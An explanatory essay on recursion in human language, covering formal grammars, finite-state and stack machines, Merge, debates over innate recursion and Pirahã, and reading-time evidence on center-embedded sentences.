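# Recursion in Human Language, the Brain and Artificial Neural Networks

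## What is recursion in language, and what would count as having it?

In linguistics, recursion is the property of a rule or procedure that can apply to its own output any number of times. It is the usual explanation of how a speaker with a finite brain can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences, a capacity that Wilhelm von Humboldt described in 1836 as the "infinite employment of finite means". Noam Chomsky gave the idea a mathematical form in the 1950s. In 2002, Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that syntactic recursion is the only part of the language faculty specific both to humans and to language. Sauerland and Trotzke (2011), in *Biolinguistic Perspectives on Recursion*, trace this history and add that many of the debates started by the proposal were still unresolved nearly ten years later.

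English grammar appears to allow clauses to be nested inside one another without limit, yet most people lose track after two or three levels. The brain may run a general recursive procedure and run out of memory, or it may run a bounded procedure that only resembles a recursive one over the short range people use. Artificial neural networks also handle some nested sentences and fail on others, so they offer a second kind of system to compare with the human one. However, this evidence cannot support either explanation until "recursion" has a settled meaning.

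### A small grammar

"The cat the dog chased ran" is clumsy but grammatical. It means that the dog chased the cat and the cat ran. A context-free grammar can generate this sentence. Such a grammar is a set of rewriting rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a context-free grammar by four parts: the terminal symbols (here, English words), the non-terminal symbols (here, categories such as "noun phrase"), a start symbol and the rules. Seven rules are enough to generate the example sentence. In these rules, S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, RC for relative clause, N for noun, Vi for a verb without an object and Vt for a verb with one. A vertical bar separates alternatives.

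```
1.  S  → NP Vi
2.  NP → the N
3.  NP → the N RC
4.  RC → NP Vt
5.  N  → cat | dog | rat
6.  Vi → ran
7.  Vt → chased | bit
```

A derivation begins with S and rewrites one symbol after another until only words remain:

```
S
NP Vi                         (rule 1)
the N RC Vi                   (rule 3)
the N NP Vt Vi                (rule 4)
the N the N Vt Vi             (rule 2)
the cat the dog chased ran    (rules 5, 6, 7)
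```

To go one level deeper, return to the fourth line and rewrite its NP by rule 3 instead of rule 2:

```
the N NP Vt Vi
the N the N RC Vt Vi                      (rule 3)
the N the N NP Vt Vt Vi                   (rule 4)
the N the N the N Vt Vt Vi                (rule 2)
the cat the dog the rat bit chased ran    (rules 5, 6, 7)
```

The extra level required no extra rule, because rule 3 expands a noun phrase (NP) to include a relative clause (RC), rule 4 puts a noun phrase inside that clause, and rule 3 can then apply again. This recursion is indirect because NP reappears only through RC. A rule such as NP → NP PP, where PP is a prepositional phrase like "with the green car", is directly recursive because NP appears on both sides.

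In the finished sentence, the noun phrase "the dog" sits inside a larger one, "the cat the dog chased", with words of the larger phrase on both sides. Sauerland and Trotzke recount that Chomsky defined this pattern in 1959 and named it self-embedding. In his definition, some symbol A must yield a string φAψ in which neither φ nor ψ is empty. It is handier to use "self-embedding" more loosely, for any phrase inside another phrase of the same type, and "center-embedding" for the case with outer material on both sides. Depth is the number of phrases of one type inside the outermost one. The sentence about the cat and the dog has depth 1, and adding the rat brings it to 2.

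### Hierarchy, iteration and embedding at the edge

Plenty of structure in language is hierarchical without being recursive. "The cat ran" contains a noun phrase inside a sentence, but no phrase inside another of its own type. *Recursion beyond language* (Martins, Cook and Villringer, 2026) gives a general example with the rules A → A[B] and B → B[C], which build the hierarchy A[B[C]]. These rules can place any number of Bs side by side, but they can never create more levels than there are rules. Unlimited depth requires a category that reappears inside itself.

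Iteration is harder to distinguish from recursion, since both repeat an operation. *Recursion and Cognitive Science* (Lobina and García-Albea, 2009) illustrates the difference with the factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The recursive method computes 4! as 4 × 3!, which requires 3!, which in turn requires 2!, and so on down to 1! = 1. It then completes the postponed multiplications: 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. The iterative method keeps a counter and a running product, and updates the product from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24. The recursive method has to store a growing number of unfinished multiplications, while the iterative method stores a fixed number of values. Every task that a recursive process can solve also has an iterative solution, so a correct answer does not show which kind of process produced it.

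The same difference in memory appears within grammar. Two rules produce the sentence "Clara said that Anna thought that Ben left", an example adapted from Martins and colleagues. The rules are S → NP VP and VP → V that S, where VP is a verb phrase, and together they are as recursive as rules 3 and 4 above. But each new clause comes at the right-hand edge of the one before. No word after "Clara said that" has to agree with it, so a device that only checks the word sequence doesn't need to remember those words, though this doesn't apply to working out who said what. Sentences of this type can therefore grow indefinitely without the device needing more memory. *One model for the learning of language* gives a still simpler case, the row of adjectives in "the adorable, friendly, young monkey". A device with a single internal state can produce the row by emitting an adjective and returning to the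 same state each time.

### Finite-state machines and stacks

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states. Each incoming word moves it from one state to the next, and its current state is its only memory of the earlier words. Four states are enough for the sentence about Clara. In the first state, the machine accepts a name and moves to the second. From the second state, "left" leads to a final state, while "said" or "thought" leads to a third state, from which "that" leads back to the first. The machine can repeat this loop any number of times.

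A machine of this kind can track a dependency, meaning a link between two words that must match, over any distance. Fitch and Friederici (2012) point out in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* that it can check whether a string that starts with *a* also ends with *a*, however many *b*'s come between, because one state can stand for "started with *a*". The machine fails when too many dependencies are open at once.

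The present tense makes this visible, because English verbs then show whether their subject is singular or plural: "the cats the dog the rats bite chases run". Three nouns, each singular or plural, allow eight combinations, and each combination requires a different sequence of verb forms. If a machine has fewer than eight states, at least two combinations must lead to the same state after the third noun. The machine then treats them alike, so it either accepts a wrong ending or rejects a right one. Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) stated the general result that a sentence with m such dependencies requires at least 2^m states. Ten nouns require 1,024, and no fixed number is enough for every depth. His English examples were "if ... then", "either ... or" and "the man who said that ... is arriving today", each of which can fill the gap in another. He concluded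 that English is not a finite-state language.

A stack, a memory from which the item stored last comes out first, solves this problem. Fitch and Friederici compare it to a stack of cafeteria trays. Given "the cat the dog the rat bit chased ran", a device with a stack stores "cat", then "dog", then "rat". At "bit" it removes the top item, "rat", which is the subject of "bit". At "chased" it removes "dog", and at "ran" it removes "cat", leaving the stack empty at the end of the sentence. This works because the verbs in a center-embedded sentence come in the reverse order of their subjects.

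A finite-state machine with an unlimited stack can recognize every language that a context-free grammar generates. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks grammars by how powerful a machine they require. Finite-state languages are the lowest class, and context-free languages are the next. The highest class requires a Turing machine, which can read and write anywhere on an unlimited tape. Human languages seem to need slightly more than context-free power, because Dutch and Swiss German contain crossed dependencies, in which the first noun goes with the first verb and the second noun with the second verb. A queue suits this pattern because it returns items in the order they were stored.

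### What finite memory implies

Chomsky's proof depends on unlimited nesting, which no physical device can handle. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so by his bound it can keep track of at most b unresolved singular-or-plural choices at a time. This limit applies to both laptops and brains, and noise in the neurons presumably lowers it further in brains.

A device with a three-slot stack accepts exactly the same sentences as a device that has no stack but has a separate state for every combination of three nouns. Both succeed at three nouns and fail at four, so neither result shows whether a device contains a recursive mechanism.

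Chomsky wrote that if sentence-building processes have an upper bound, a finite-state grammar is technically possible, since a list is a trivial case of one, but it will be too complex to be of much use or interest. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, argued instead that the word strings of natural languages are finite-state. He derived explicit upper bounds on the number of states, low enough for the computers of his day, and based one of his arguments on an early mathematical model of neurons.

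Fitch and Friederici prefer a stack of limited depth because it breaks down where people do. Long distances between related words don't impair it, but several levels of embedding do. They also repeat an argument about learning from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. In one of their sentences, fifteen words separate "woman" from its verb "seems". A model that predicts each word from the previous fifteen would need to learn more than a billion separate probabilities, even on generous assumptions. This is a strong objection to the idea that children learn language by storing word sequences. It has less force against a device whose states share parameters, as those of a neural network do, so it does not rule out bounded mechanisms in general.

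### Counting and matching

Experimenters have often tested for recursion with artificial strings instead of sentences. They most often use aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The rules X → aXb and X → nothing generate the whole set, and the first is the simplest form of center-embedding. No finite-state machine accepts all of these strings and no others, so success on them looks like evidence of nesting.

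Accepting strings of the form aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's) is much weaker evidence of recursion than it seems, because a device can do it by counting. It adds 1 to a counter at each a, subtracts 1 at each b, and accepts the string if no a follows a b and the counter ends at zero. With no limit on n, this is more than a finite-state machine can do, but the procedure doesn't link any particular a to a particular b. A learner might also use a simpler strategy, such as accepting any a's followed by any b's, or memorizing aabb and aaabbb as fixed patterns. To rule these out, Fitch and Friederici recommend testing with strings that have unequal numbers of a's and b's, and with strings longer than any in training. They report that the Dutch participants in one experiment rejected unequal strings but didn't notice when the wrong a's and b's were paired, so they had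 apparently counted. In later experiments, people with suitable training learned the pairings too.

The better test uses distinct pairs, so that A1 goes only with B1 and A2 only with B2. A1 A2 B2 B1 is then correct and A1 A2 B1 B2 is not. Both strings contain the same items, so even a separate counter for each kind of pair ends at zero for both. To tell them apart, a device has to remember the order of the A's. Relative clauses have this form. In "the boy the dog chases falls", an example from *Recalling sequences from memory can explain the distribution of recursive structures in natural languages* (2025), "boy" is A1, "dog" is A2, "chases" is B2 and "falls" is B1. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (Chomsky, 1956) gives a minimal artificial version with four rules, Z → aZa, Z → bZb, Z → aa and Z → bb, which generate mirror-image strings such as abba and baab, but never abab.

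Bracket languages, also known as Dyck languages, isolate the same ability and are a standard test for artificial networks. Cotterell and colleagues define a bracket language as the set of all correctly nested strings over some number of bracket types. With round brackets alone, a counter that never falls below zero is enough to check a string such as (()()). With round and square brackets together, ([]) is correct and ([)] is not, and counting cannot distinguish them. A table of memorized states can still check such strings up to any fixed depth.

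### Structure, rule and procedure

The claim that language is recursive can mean that sentences have recursive structure, that the grammar contains a recursive rule, or that the brain runs a recursive procedure. People easily conflate these claims, but none of them guarantees the next.

A grammar can put noun phrases inside noun phrases without a recursive rule. Suppose we replace NP in the small grammar with three symbols, NP0, NP1 and NP2, where NP0 can contain NP1, NP1 can contain NP2, and NP2 can contain no further noun phrase. The new grammar still produces "the cat the dog the rat bit chased ran", but no symbol leads back to itself and the nesting stops at depth 2. Sauerland and Trotzke observe that whether a structure counts as recursive also depends on how finely a theory divides phrases into types. "The cat ran" has no recursion if sentences and noun phrases are different types.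 In Chomsky's later theory, an operation called Merge joins two syntactic objects into one and can then apply to the result. All phrases are of one type for Merge, so every sentence of three or more words involves recursion.

A recursive rule need not run as a recursive process. The four-state loop handles Clara and Anna without postponing anything. Lobina and García-Albea complain that linguists applied the term "recursion" to mechanisms in the 1950s and later transferred it to structures. In 2009 they wrote that nobody had yet tested whether the human parser, the mechanism that assigns structure to incoming words, builds that structure recursively. Bursley (2020), in *Evidence for Recursive Operations in Human Cognition*, still described the status of such operations as obscure and partly blamed the same confusion over the term.

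*On recursion* (Watumull, Hauser and colleagues, 2014) draws the sharpest distinction between recursion and embedding. It treats recursion as a property of the procedure that generates sentences, whatever the output, and calls equating it with embedding a fallacy. On that view, a language without embedded clauses would not be evidence against recursion. The logic is sound, but if a missing output cannot count against the procedure, the evidence has to come from other sources, such as the course of learning, the pattern of errors or brain activity.

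Their argument relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a speaker's grammar allows, and performance, which is what the speaker manages in real time with limited memory. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that nests a dog, a mouse, a rat and a snake inside a remark about a cat. The sentence is grammatical but impossible to follow, and people rarely nest more than three deep in ordinary use. Watumull and colleagues compare the grammar to a program for π, which determines the third and thousandth digits even when the machine has room to write only two.

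If every failure can be attributed to performance, no observation can test the claim about competence. A stricter definition avoids this problem by calling a mechanism truly recursive if it treats every level of nesting alike, so that only memory limits its depth. Such a mechanism should handle deeper nesting as soon as it has more memory, without learning anything new. Chomsky has claimed that people can do this when they have external aids such as paper. A mechanism with separate ways of handling depths 1 and 2 would not improve at depth 3 with more memory alone. The test is imperfect because a person with a pencil may work out the sentence by a deliberate method that has little to do with ordinary comprehension.

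### Language models and the networks behind them

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. In the informal definition of Cotterell and colleagues, it gives a probability to each possible next symbol, including a special end symbol, based on the string so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these: p(first word) × p(second word, given the first) × ... × p(end, given all the words). Training adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the words that actually come next in a large body of text. Researchers can then test for nesting from these probabilities alone, by comparing those of "run" and "runs" after "the cats the dog chases". The definition allows any device that computes such probabilities, such as a finite-state machine, a context-free grammar with a probability on each rule, or a neural network.

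A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state. At each word it computes h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b), where x_t is the current word in numerical form, h_{t−1} is the previous state, W, U and b are the settings that training adjusts, and f is a simple non-linear function. The network is recurrent because it repeatedly applies this operation, with the same settings, to its own output. But this does not give it a stack, and it has to fit everything it retains about earlier nouns into h. Fitch and Friederici note that surprisingly simple recurrent networks are in principle as powerful as a Turing machine, though getting them to perform such tasks in practice has proved difficult or impossible. The theoretical result requires numbers of unlimited precision. On a real computer, a recurrent network with a hidden state of fixed size is a finite-state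 machine with an enormous number of states.

A transformer, the design behind most current large language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for each earlier word instead of compressing the earlier text into one state. An operation called attention compares the current position with all the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up their contents in proportion to the weights. When the network predicts the verb after "the cats the dog chases", it can therefore draw on "cats" directly, regardless of the words in between. It repeats the operation through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Its memory grows with the text, up to a maximum length, but the number of successive steps it can take before it predicts the next word is the same at every depth of nesting, unless it first writes out intermediate steps as text.

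## Do human grammars contain unbounded recursion?

Every sentence ever spoken has been finite, with a finite depth of nesting. The claim that grammars allow unlimited nesting therefore depends on a theory of what produces sentences. In Chomsky's later theory, an operation called Merge builds every phrase and can always apply again. Some researchers instead explain the same sentences by learned patterns. Others accept recursive descriptions of language but doubt that anything in the brain corresponds to them.

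### Merge

Merge combines two objects, A and B, into the set {A, B}. Each object can be a word or a set that Merge formed earlier. The derivation below builds "the cat the dog chased ran". It follows one common analysis of relative clauses and leaves out tense and other unpronounced elements.

```
1.  {the, dog}
2.  {chased, cat}
3.  {{the, dog}, {chased, cat}}
4.  {cat, {{the, dog}, {chased, cat}}}
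5.  {the, {cat, {{the, dog}, {chased, cat}}}}
6.  {{the, {cat, {{the, dog}, {chased, cat}}}}, ran}
```

Most steps join two separate objects, which Chomsky calls external Merge. Step 4 is internal Merge, because "cat" is already part of the structure. It now occurs twice, once as the object of "chased" and once as the noun that the relative clause describes. Speakers pronounce only the higher copy. Sets have no order, so a separate system must put the words in order.

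We can add the rat by replacing {the, dog} at step 3 with {the, {dog, {{the, rat}, {bit, dog}}}} and continuing as before. Merge treats a large set the same way it treats a single word, so a brain that ran it would be truly recursive. However, Merge is not a procedure for understanding speech, because the derivation starts with "the dog", in the middle of the sentence, while a listener hears "the cat" first.

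### The recursion-only hypothesis

If Merge is nearly all there is to grammar, an ape's brain needed few changes to make language possible. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) developed a hypothesis of this kind in *The Faculty of Language*. They distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes the systems for speech and meaning, from a narrow one, which is the abstract computational system alone. They proposed that most or all of the broad faculty uses mechanisms that other animals share, and that the narrow faculty consists only of recursion and is unique to humans. Recursion might have evolved for a purpose other than language, such as navigation, number or social relationships.

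Hauser and colleagues argued that sentences have no maximum length, because anyone can lengthen a supposed longest sentence by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it. They also noted that sentences are made of whole words, so there are six-word and seven-word sentences but none of six and a half words. They called this combination discrete infinity and compared it to the natural numbers. Working memory and lung capacity limit what people say and understand, but Hauser and colleagues placed both outside the language faculty, even in its broad sense.

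Pinker and Jackendoff (2005), in *The faculty of language*, replied that much of what is special to language has nothing to do with recursion. For example, a case marker cannot contain another case marker, and a pronoun cannot contain another pronoun, but both help to show who did what to whom and seem to have no use outside language. They made similar arguments about speech sounds and words. They also cited a rare inherited disorder caused by a mutation in one gene, *FOXP2*. People with the disorder have trouble with articulation, comprehension and several areas of grammar, so the damage is not confined to recursion. The normal human version of the gene evolved under natural selection after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Pinker and Jackendoff concluded that language evolved piecemeal, and suspected that the recursion-only hypothesis was based more on Chomsky's current theory of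 syntax than on evidence.

Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied in *The Evolution of the Language Faculty* that the hypothesis did not depend on that theory. They said that most of these examples belonged to the broad faculty, because related abilities exist in other species or in music, and that the narrow faculty might be empty. They gave four reasons for placing recursion in the narrow faculty: most linguists consider it indispensable to syntax, no known animal communication system shows it, monkeys had failed to learn even simple phrase structure, and the clear cases in other human domains, such as mathematical formulas, depend on language. Only the agreement among linguists bears on whether grammars are recursive at all, and it is not independent evidence.

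The hypothesis also became less definite. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005), in *The nature of the language faculty and its implications*, pointed out that within one paragraph of the answer, recursion was first the only component of the narrow faculty, then a significant one, then one among others. They also objected to counting a trait as unique only if nothing like it exists elsewhere, because evolution usually modifies what is already there and almost nothing would meet that standard. To show that recursion is not specific to language, they printed a display of x's that viewers see as pairs, clusters of pairs, squares of clusters and arrays of squares, a grouping that could continue indefinitely. Viewers do see several levels, but whether one procedure produces all of them is as open a question for vision as it is for sentences, which weakens the counterexample.

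Throughout this exchange, both sides accepted that the syntax of most languages is recursive. They disagreed about what else is special to language.

### Learned patterns instead of a recursive rule

In *The language faculty that wasn't*, Christiansen and Chater (2015) reject both recursion as a built-in property of grammar and the idea of an innate language faculty. On their usage-based account, speakers learn particular nested constructions from examples and generalize from them to a limited extent. Speakers do this using general sequence-learning abilities, like those involved in planning and movement. Sentences can therefore have recursive structure even though no recursive mechanism produces them.

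They compare two sentences with roughly the same meaning:

- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

People easily understand the sentence that begins with "the mouse" but can hardly follow the one that begins with "the dog." A recursive grammar generates both, so it needs a separate memory limit to explain the difference. Christiansen and Chater prefer a single account of people's actual performance, in which the difficulty comes from how people learn and process sequences.

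Christiansen and Chater's main argument against a recursive grammar with a fixed memory limit is that people vary too much. Center-embedded sentences caused different amounts of difficulty for Spanish and English readers, even when the Spanish sentences lacked their usual grammatical endings. Training improved comprehension of relative clauses in adults and in three- and four-year-olds, and people with more education understand complex recursive sentences better. Christiansen and Chater think speakers of different languages are very unlikely to have different biological limits on memory. That seems right, but a recursive mechanism could also benefit from practice, because a reader who recognizes familiar word patterns faster has less to hold in memory at once. The variation is therefore stronger evidence against a simple fixed limit than against recursion itself.

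Christiansen and Chater also argue on evolutionary grounds that languages adapted to brains, rather than brains to the details of languages. The visual system had tens of millions of years to adapt to a stable world, while language is perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 years old and changes much faster than genes do. They concede that this does not exclude a very small language faculty, since a modest mutation could conceivably have produced a mechanism for recursion.

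If languages adapted to learners, they should avoid patterns that are hard to learn as sequences. The phrase "buildings from cities with smog" keeps each preposition next to its noun. A language that put "from" and "with" after their nouns, but kept the whole modifying phrase after "buildings", would produce "buildings cities smog with from", which is center-embedded. Christiansen and Chater report an experiment by Reeder that compared two artificial languages, one with consistent ordering rules and one that mixed them. Participants heard strings of nonsense words and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right 61.0% of the time for the consistent language and 52.7% for the mixed one. Guessing would give 50%. A second experiment with abstract shapes instead of words gave very similar results.

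Reeder's experiments support a general learning bias against mixed orders, though the effect was small. The experiments do not show how people process the nested phrases they learn, because a recursive device with little memory would also perform poorly on many nouns in a row. Simulations with small recurrent networks also support the usage-based account, because those networks have no built-in recursive grammar.

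The usage-based account predicts that experience with one level of nesting helps only somewhat with the next, whereas a truly recursive mechanism would handle the next level without further learning.

### Is infinity an observation?

A mechanism without recursion might produce sentences that have a recursive description, just as an iterative method can compute a factorial. Arsenijević and Hinzen, in *Recursion as a Human Universal and as a Primitive*, argue that language is formally recursive but that the mechanisms that generate it need not be. They add that recursion may still be a hallmark of human nature, though it may not be found in grammar.

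Luuk and Luuk (2012) argue in *Natural language* that iteration, which is generally simpler than recursion and needs fewer resources, is enough to explain how people perform in both language and arithmetic. This explanation works well for clauses added at the edge of a sentence, but when clauses are center-embedded, an iterative process still has to store the unmatched nouns.

The usual argument that grammars are recursive is that a language has infinitely many sentences, and a finite brain can specify an infinite set only with recursive rules. Luuk and Luuk see the infinity of language as the only reason to assume recursion. Kotowski and Härtl say the claim that language is infinite appears almost everywhere in generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz attacked this claim in *Recursion and the Infinitude Claim* (2010).

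The argument for unbounded recursion assumes that because we can lengthen some sentences, we can lengthen every sentence. Anyone can check that "Mary thinks that Clara left" is English and remains English with "Ben said that" in front, but nobody can check this for a sentence of a billion words. A limit of exactly a billion words would be arbitrary, but it is consistent with every sentence ever observed. To rule it out, a linguist has to assume that lengthening always works, and that assumption already implies the infinity that the argument was meant to prove.

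*Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) identifies a related circular argument. Hauser and colleagues derived infinity from recursion, while linguists often use infinity to justify recursion. The paper concludes that discrete infinity is a modeling choice. Pullum argues in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language* that other choices are possible, and presents an alternative to generative grammars. In this alternative, a grammar is a set of conditions that sentences must meet, such as agreement between a verb and its subject. The conditions apply to sentences of any length but do not determine how many sentences there are.

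Unbounded grammars are still a reasonable choice. A rule with no depth limit is shorter than a set of separate rules for each depth, and it captures that relative clauses have the same form wherever they occur. But a short description is convenient for linguists whether or not the brain uses it, so the infinity of language is not evidence for a recursive mechanism in the brain.

### The Pirahã dispute

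The Pirahã are about 800 hunter-gatherers in the Amazon rainforest, and almost all of them speak only their own language. In *Cultural constraints on grammar and cognition in Pirahã*, Everett (2005) claimed that this language has no embedding, and that it also lacks numbers, terms for quantification and color terms. He attributed all these gaps to a cultural rule that limits conversation to the speakers' immediate experience.

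The claim reversed part of Everett's earlier description. Sakel and Stapert recount that in 1986 Everett classified the suffix *-sai* as an obligatory sign of embedding in conditional clauses, but by 2005 he no longer thought that it marked subordination. In *Pirahã Exceptionality*, Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) reexamined the evidence and disputed both Everett's grammatical analysis and his cultural explanation. They pointed out that Pirahã's ban on stacking possessors before a noun, as in "John's brother's house", also exists in languages whose speakers have no such cultural rule. German, for example, allows "Marias Auto" (Maria's car), but that phrase cannot itself be a possessor before another noun.

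In *Pirahã culture and grammar*, Everett (2009) maintained his original analysis and concluded that Pirahã refuted the 2002 hypothesis. Whether it does depends on what Hauser and colleagues meant by recursion. Nevins and colleagues took them to mean the repeated use of Merge, in which case Pirahã's many sentences of more than two words are all recursive. Everett (2013) objected that taking criticisms like Chomsky's seriously would make Chomsky's work non-empirical. In *Composition, not infinity*, Gibson (2024) argues that the 2002 text equates recursion with self-embedding. Gibson also reports emails in which Chomsky accused Everett of deliberately misrepresenting the 2002 text, though not the Pirahã data. Gibson disputes the accusation.

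The "Mary thinks that" example supports Gibson's reading because it involves self-embedding. But even if Nevins and colleagues are right about the intended meaning, longer sentences don't establish recursion in Pirahã. A fixed template with slots for a subject, an object and a verb can produce three-word sentences without applying any operation to its own output. Such sentences are evidence of repeated Merge only if we already accept that Merge builds them. Even then, a few applications of Merge would not show that it can apply without limit.

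*A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* (Futrell, Stearns and colleagues, 2016) moved the dispute from definitions to data. The researchers assembled a corpus of 17 stories, with 1,149 sentences and 6,830 words. The missionary linguist Steve Sheldon collected 13 of the stories in the 1970s, and Everett, a co-author of the study, collected the other four. The researchers searched for nested possessors, reported speech, relative clauses, clauses used as the object of a verb, and other signs of embedding. They found no unambiguous case of a sentence inside a sentence or a noun phrase inside a noun phrase.

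Many passages were ambiguous. One can mean "I began dreaming that the foreign woman was there", with one clause inside another, or it can be two sentences, roughly "As for me, the foreign woman was there. Began dreaming." The second reading is plausible because Pirahã speakers often omit the subject, in 22% of cases by the researchers' analysis. The ending *-aó* looks like a marker of "when" clauses in 24 of its 34 occurrences on verbs, but in the other ten the clause has no suitable sentence to belong to. The case most suggestive of embedding is reported speech, which follows the verb *gá*, "speak", in 183 of 191 instances, as if the verb required it. Futrell and colleagues acknowledge that a probabilistic grammar might fit these cases better if it treated the speech as embedded.

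The corpus is also small. Nested possessors occur about 1.6 times per 1,000 sentences in a collection of English telephone conversations. At that rate the Pirahã stories would contain about two, so finding none means little. The absence of noun phrases joined by "or" is more striking, since at the English rate there would be about 13, although stories and telephone calls are different kinds of speech.

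A more serious problem is that the sentence boundaries follow Everett's judgment. They divide the stories into 1,149 sentences, whereas the original transcriptions divided the same stories into 745. The placement of a boundary can decide the question being studied, which is whether two clauses belong to one sentence.

Futrell and colleagues wrote a grammar that covers every sentence in the corpus and has no symbol that leads back to itself, so a finite-state machine can implement it. They do not claim it is the best grammar for Pirahã, and they stress that any finite set of sentences has a finite description. The study makes Everett's claim credible but does not prove it.

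### What a language without self-embedding would show

If Everett is right, not every language has self-embedding, and people can tell stories, quote each other and run a society without it. Any theory that the human brain forces self-embedding on every language would then be false.

Even if Pirahã lacked recursion, that would not show that its speakers lack a recursive mechanism. Fitch and colleagues compared the case to languages with only three vowels, which do not show that people cannot learn ten. In their view the language faculty is a toolkit, and a Pirahã child raised among Portuguese speakers would learn Portuguese as easily as any other child. Everett also insisted that he was not questioning the speakers' intelligence when he questioned the language's implications for theory.

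The toolkit defense preserves the claim that all humans have the capacity for recursion, but it gives up the evidence that would have come from finding self-embedding in every language. Legate and colleagues (2013) summarize an objection by the linguist Stephen Levinson, who finds it odd to call embedding both an optional tool and the one crucial feature specific to language. Fitch and colleagues themselves remarked that a language that functions without recursion would be a further reason to doubt that recursion evolved for communication.

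We also wouldn't learn from the grammar how Pirahã speakers organize their thoughts. In English, "John drove drunk. That's why he went to jail" expresses much the same relation as a single sentence with "because", and the listener connects the two events either way. Futrell and colleagues deliberately exclude such relations between sentences from their analysis, but note that these relations may have their own recursive structure.

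The usage-based account easily fits a language without self-embedding, since speakers would not learn a pattern they never hear. But both this account and one that posits an unused recursive mechanism predict that a Pirahã child could learn Portuguese, so that prediction cannot decide between them. Adults who speak only Pirahã would be more informative, if they have no experience of embedded clauses. Researchers could teach them sentences with one level of center-embedding and then test them on sentences with two, using a written display to reduce the load on memory. If they succeeded immediately at the new depth, that would suggest a general mechanism, unless they had used deliberate problem-solving. Needing new training at each depth would favor learned patterns.

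## Why do people fail on deeply nested sentences?

A written display can help people with nested sentences only if limited memory is why they fail after two or three levels. Miller and Chomsky (1963) gave the classic argument for this memory limit in *Finitary Models of Language Users*. They compared a speaker to someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but gets many calculations wrong in their head.

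They backed this with a formal result that, given a context-free grammar and a number m, a mechanical procedure can build a finite device that assigns the right structure to sentences with up to m levels of self-embedding. Adding memory raises m without changing the stored grammar. People should therefore have trouble with nesting in particular, whatever the length of the sentence, and the two sentences about the mouse, the cat and the dog showed that they do.

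Any finite memory must fail at some depth of nesting, but this result does not predict whether people will fail at the second level or the two-hundredth. Miller and Chomsky also had to assume that human memory for this task is small.

### How deep people go in practice

*Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analyzed 119 sentences with more than one level of center-embedding, taken from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest written examples had three levels. In speech, even two levels were practically absent. Karlsson traces the pattern to the rise of writing and to the long, elaborate sentences of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. He found no examples of the kind linguists have argued about for decades, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", where each relative clause describes the object of its own verb.

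Karlsson concluded that unlimited center-embedding is not a central design feature of language in use. But people may avoid a structure for reasons other than memory. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010) counts clauses added at the end of a sentence in English, Finnish, German and Swedish, as in "Clara said that Anna thought that Ben left". These clauses put little strain on memory, yet each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth. The fourth level is therefore about 340 times rarer than the first. If center-embedding becomes rarer at a similar rate, a sample of 119 sentences could easily contain nothing beyond depth 3, regardless of what people can understand.

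### The cost of distance

To find out what people can understand, psycholinguists measure how long readers spend on each word. Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory explains these times by the effort of connecting each new word to earlier ones. Memory of a word fades as more material arrives, so more distant words take more effort to reactivate. The theory measures distance by counting the new "discourse referents" (people, things and events) introduced after the earlier word, up to and including the new word. In practice, these are mostly nouns and tensed verbs.

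Relative clauses are the standard test, as Gordon and Lowder (2012) explain in a review. In a subject relative, the noun that the clause describes is the subject of the clause's verb, as in "the reporter who sent the photographer". In an object relative, it is the object, as in "the reporter who the photographer sent". Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, calculated the difficulty of connecting each word in "The reporter who sent the photographer to the editor hoped for a story". They did the same for the matching object relative, "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story". Words left out of the table have a difficulty of 0.

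| Word | Cost in the subject relative | Cost in the object relative |
|---|---|---|
| reporter | 1 | 1 |
| photographer | 1 | 1 |
| sent | 1 | 3 |
| to | 1 | 0 |
| editor | 1 | 1 |
| hoped | 4 | 4 |
| story | 1 | 1 |

The main difference is at "sent", which has a cost of 1 in the subject relative and 3 in the object relative. In the object relative, the reader has to connect "sent" to both its subject and its object at once. Connecting it to its subject, "the photographer", adds 1 for the sending event. Connecting it to its object, "the reporter", adds 2, for the photographer and the sending event. "Hoped" has a cost of 4 in both sentences, because the photographer, the editor, the sending and the hoping are all introduced after "the reporter".

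Grodner and Gibson had 42 people read sentences like these one word at a time, pressing a key for the next word. Readers spent 422 milliseconds on "sent" in the object relatives and 355 in the subject relatives. On "hoped" they spent almost the same time in both, 401 and 404 milliseconds. This pattern is hard to explain if difficulty comes only from lack of experience. In that case, readers should slow down at "the photographer", where the object relative departs from the usual English word order, and read "sent" easily, because by then a verb is almost certain to follow. Readers showed no delay at "the photographer".

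Difficulty rises quickly with a second level of nesting. In *The influence of referential processing on sentence complexity*, Warren and Gibson (2002) calculated difficulty scores for the verbs in "The nanny who the agency which the neighbors recommended sent was adored". The scores are 1 + 2 = 3 at "recommended", 3 + 4 = 7 at "sent" and 5 at "was adored", so the middle verb should be the hardest. Replacing "the neighbors" with "you" lowers the scores to 2, 5 and 4, because every conversation already includes a "you" and the reader has nobody new to keep in mind.

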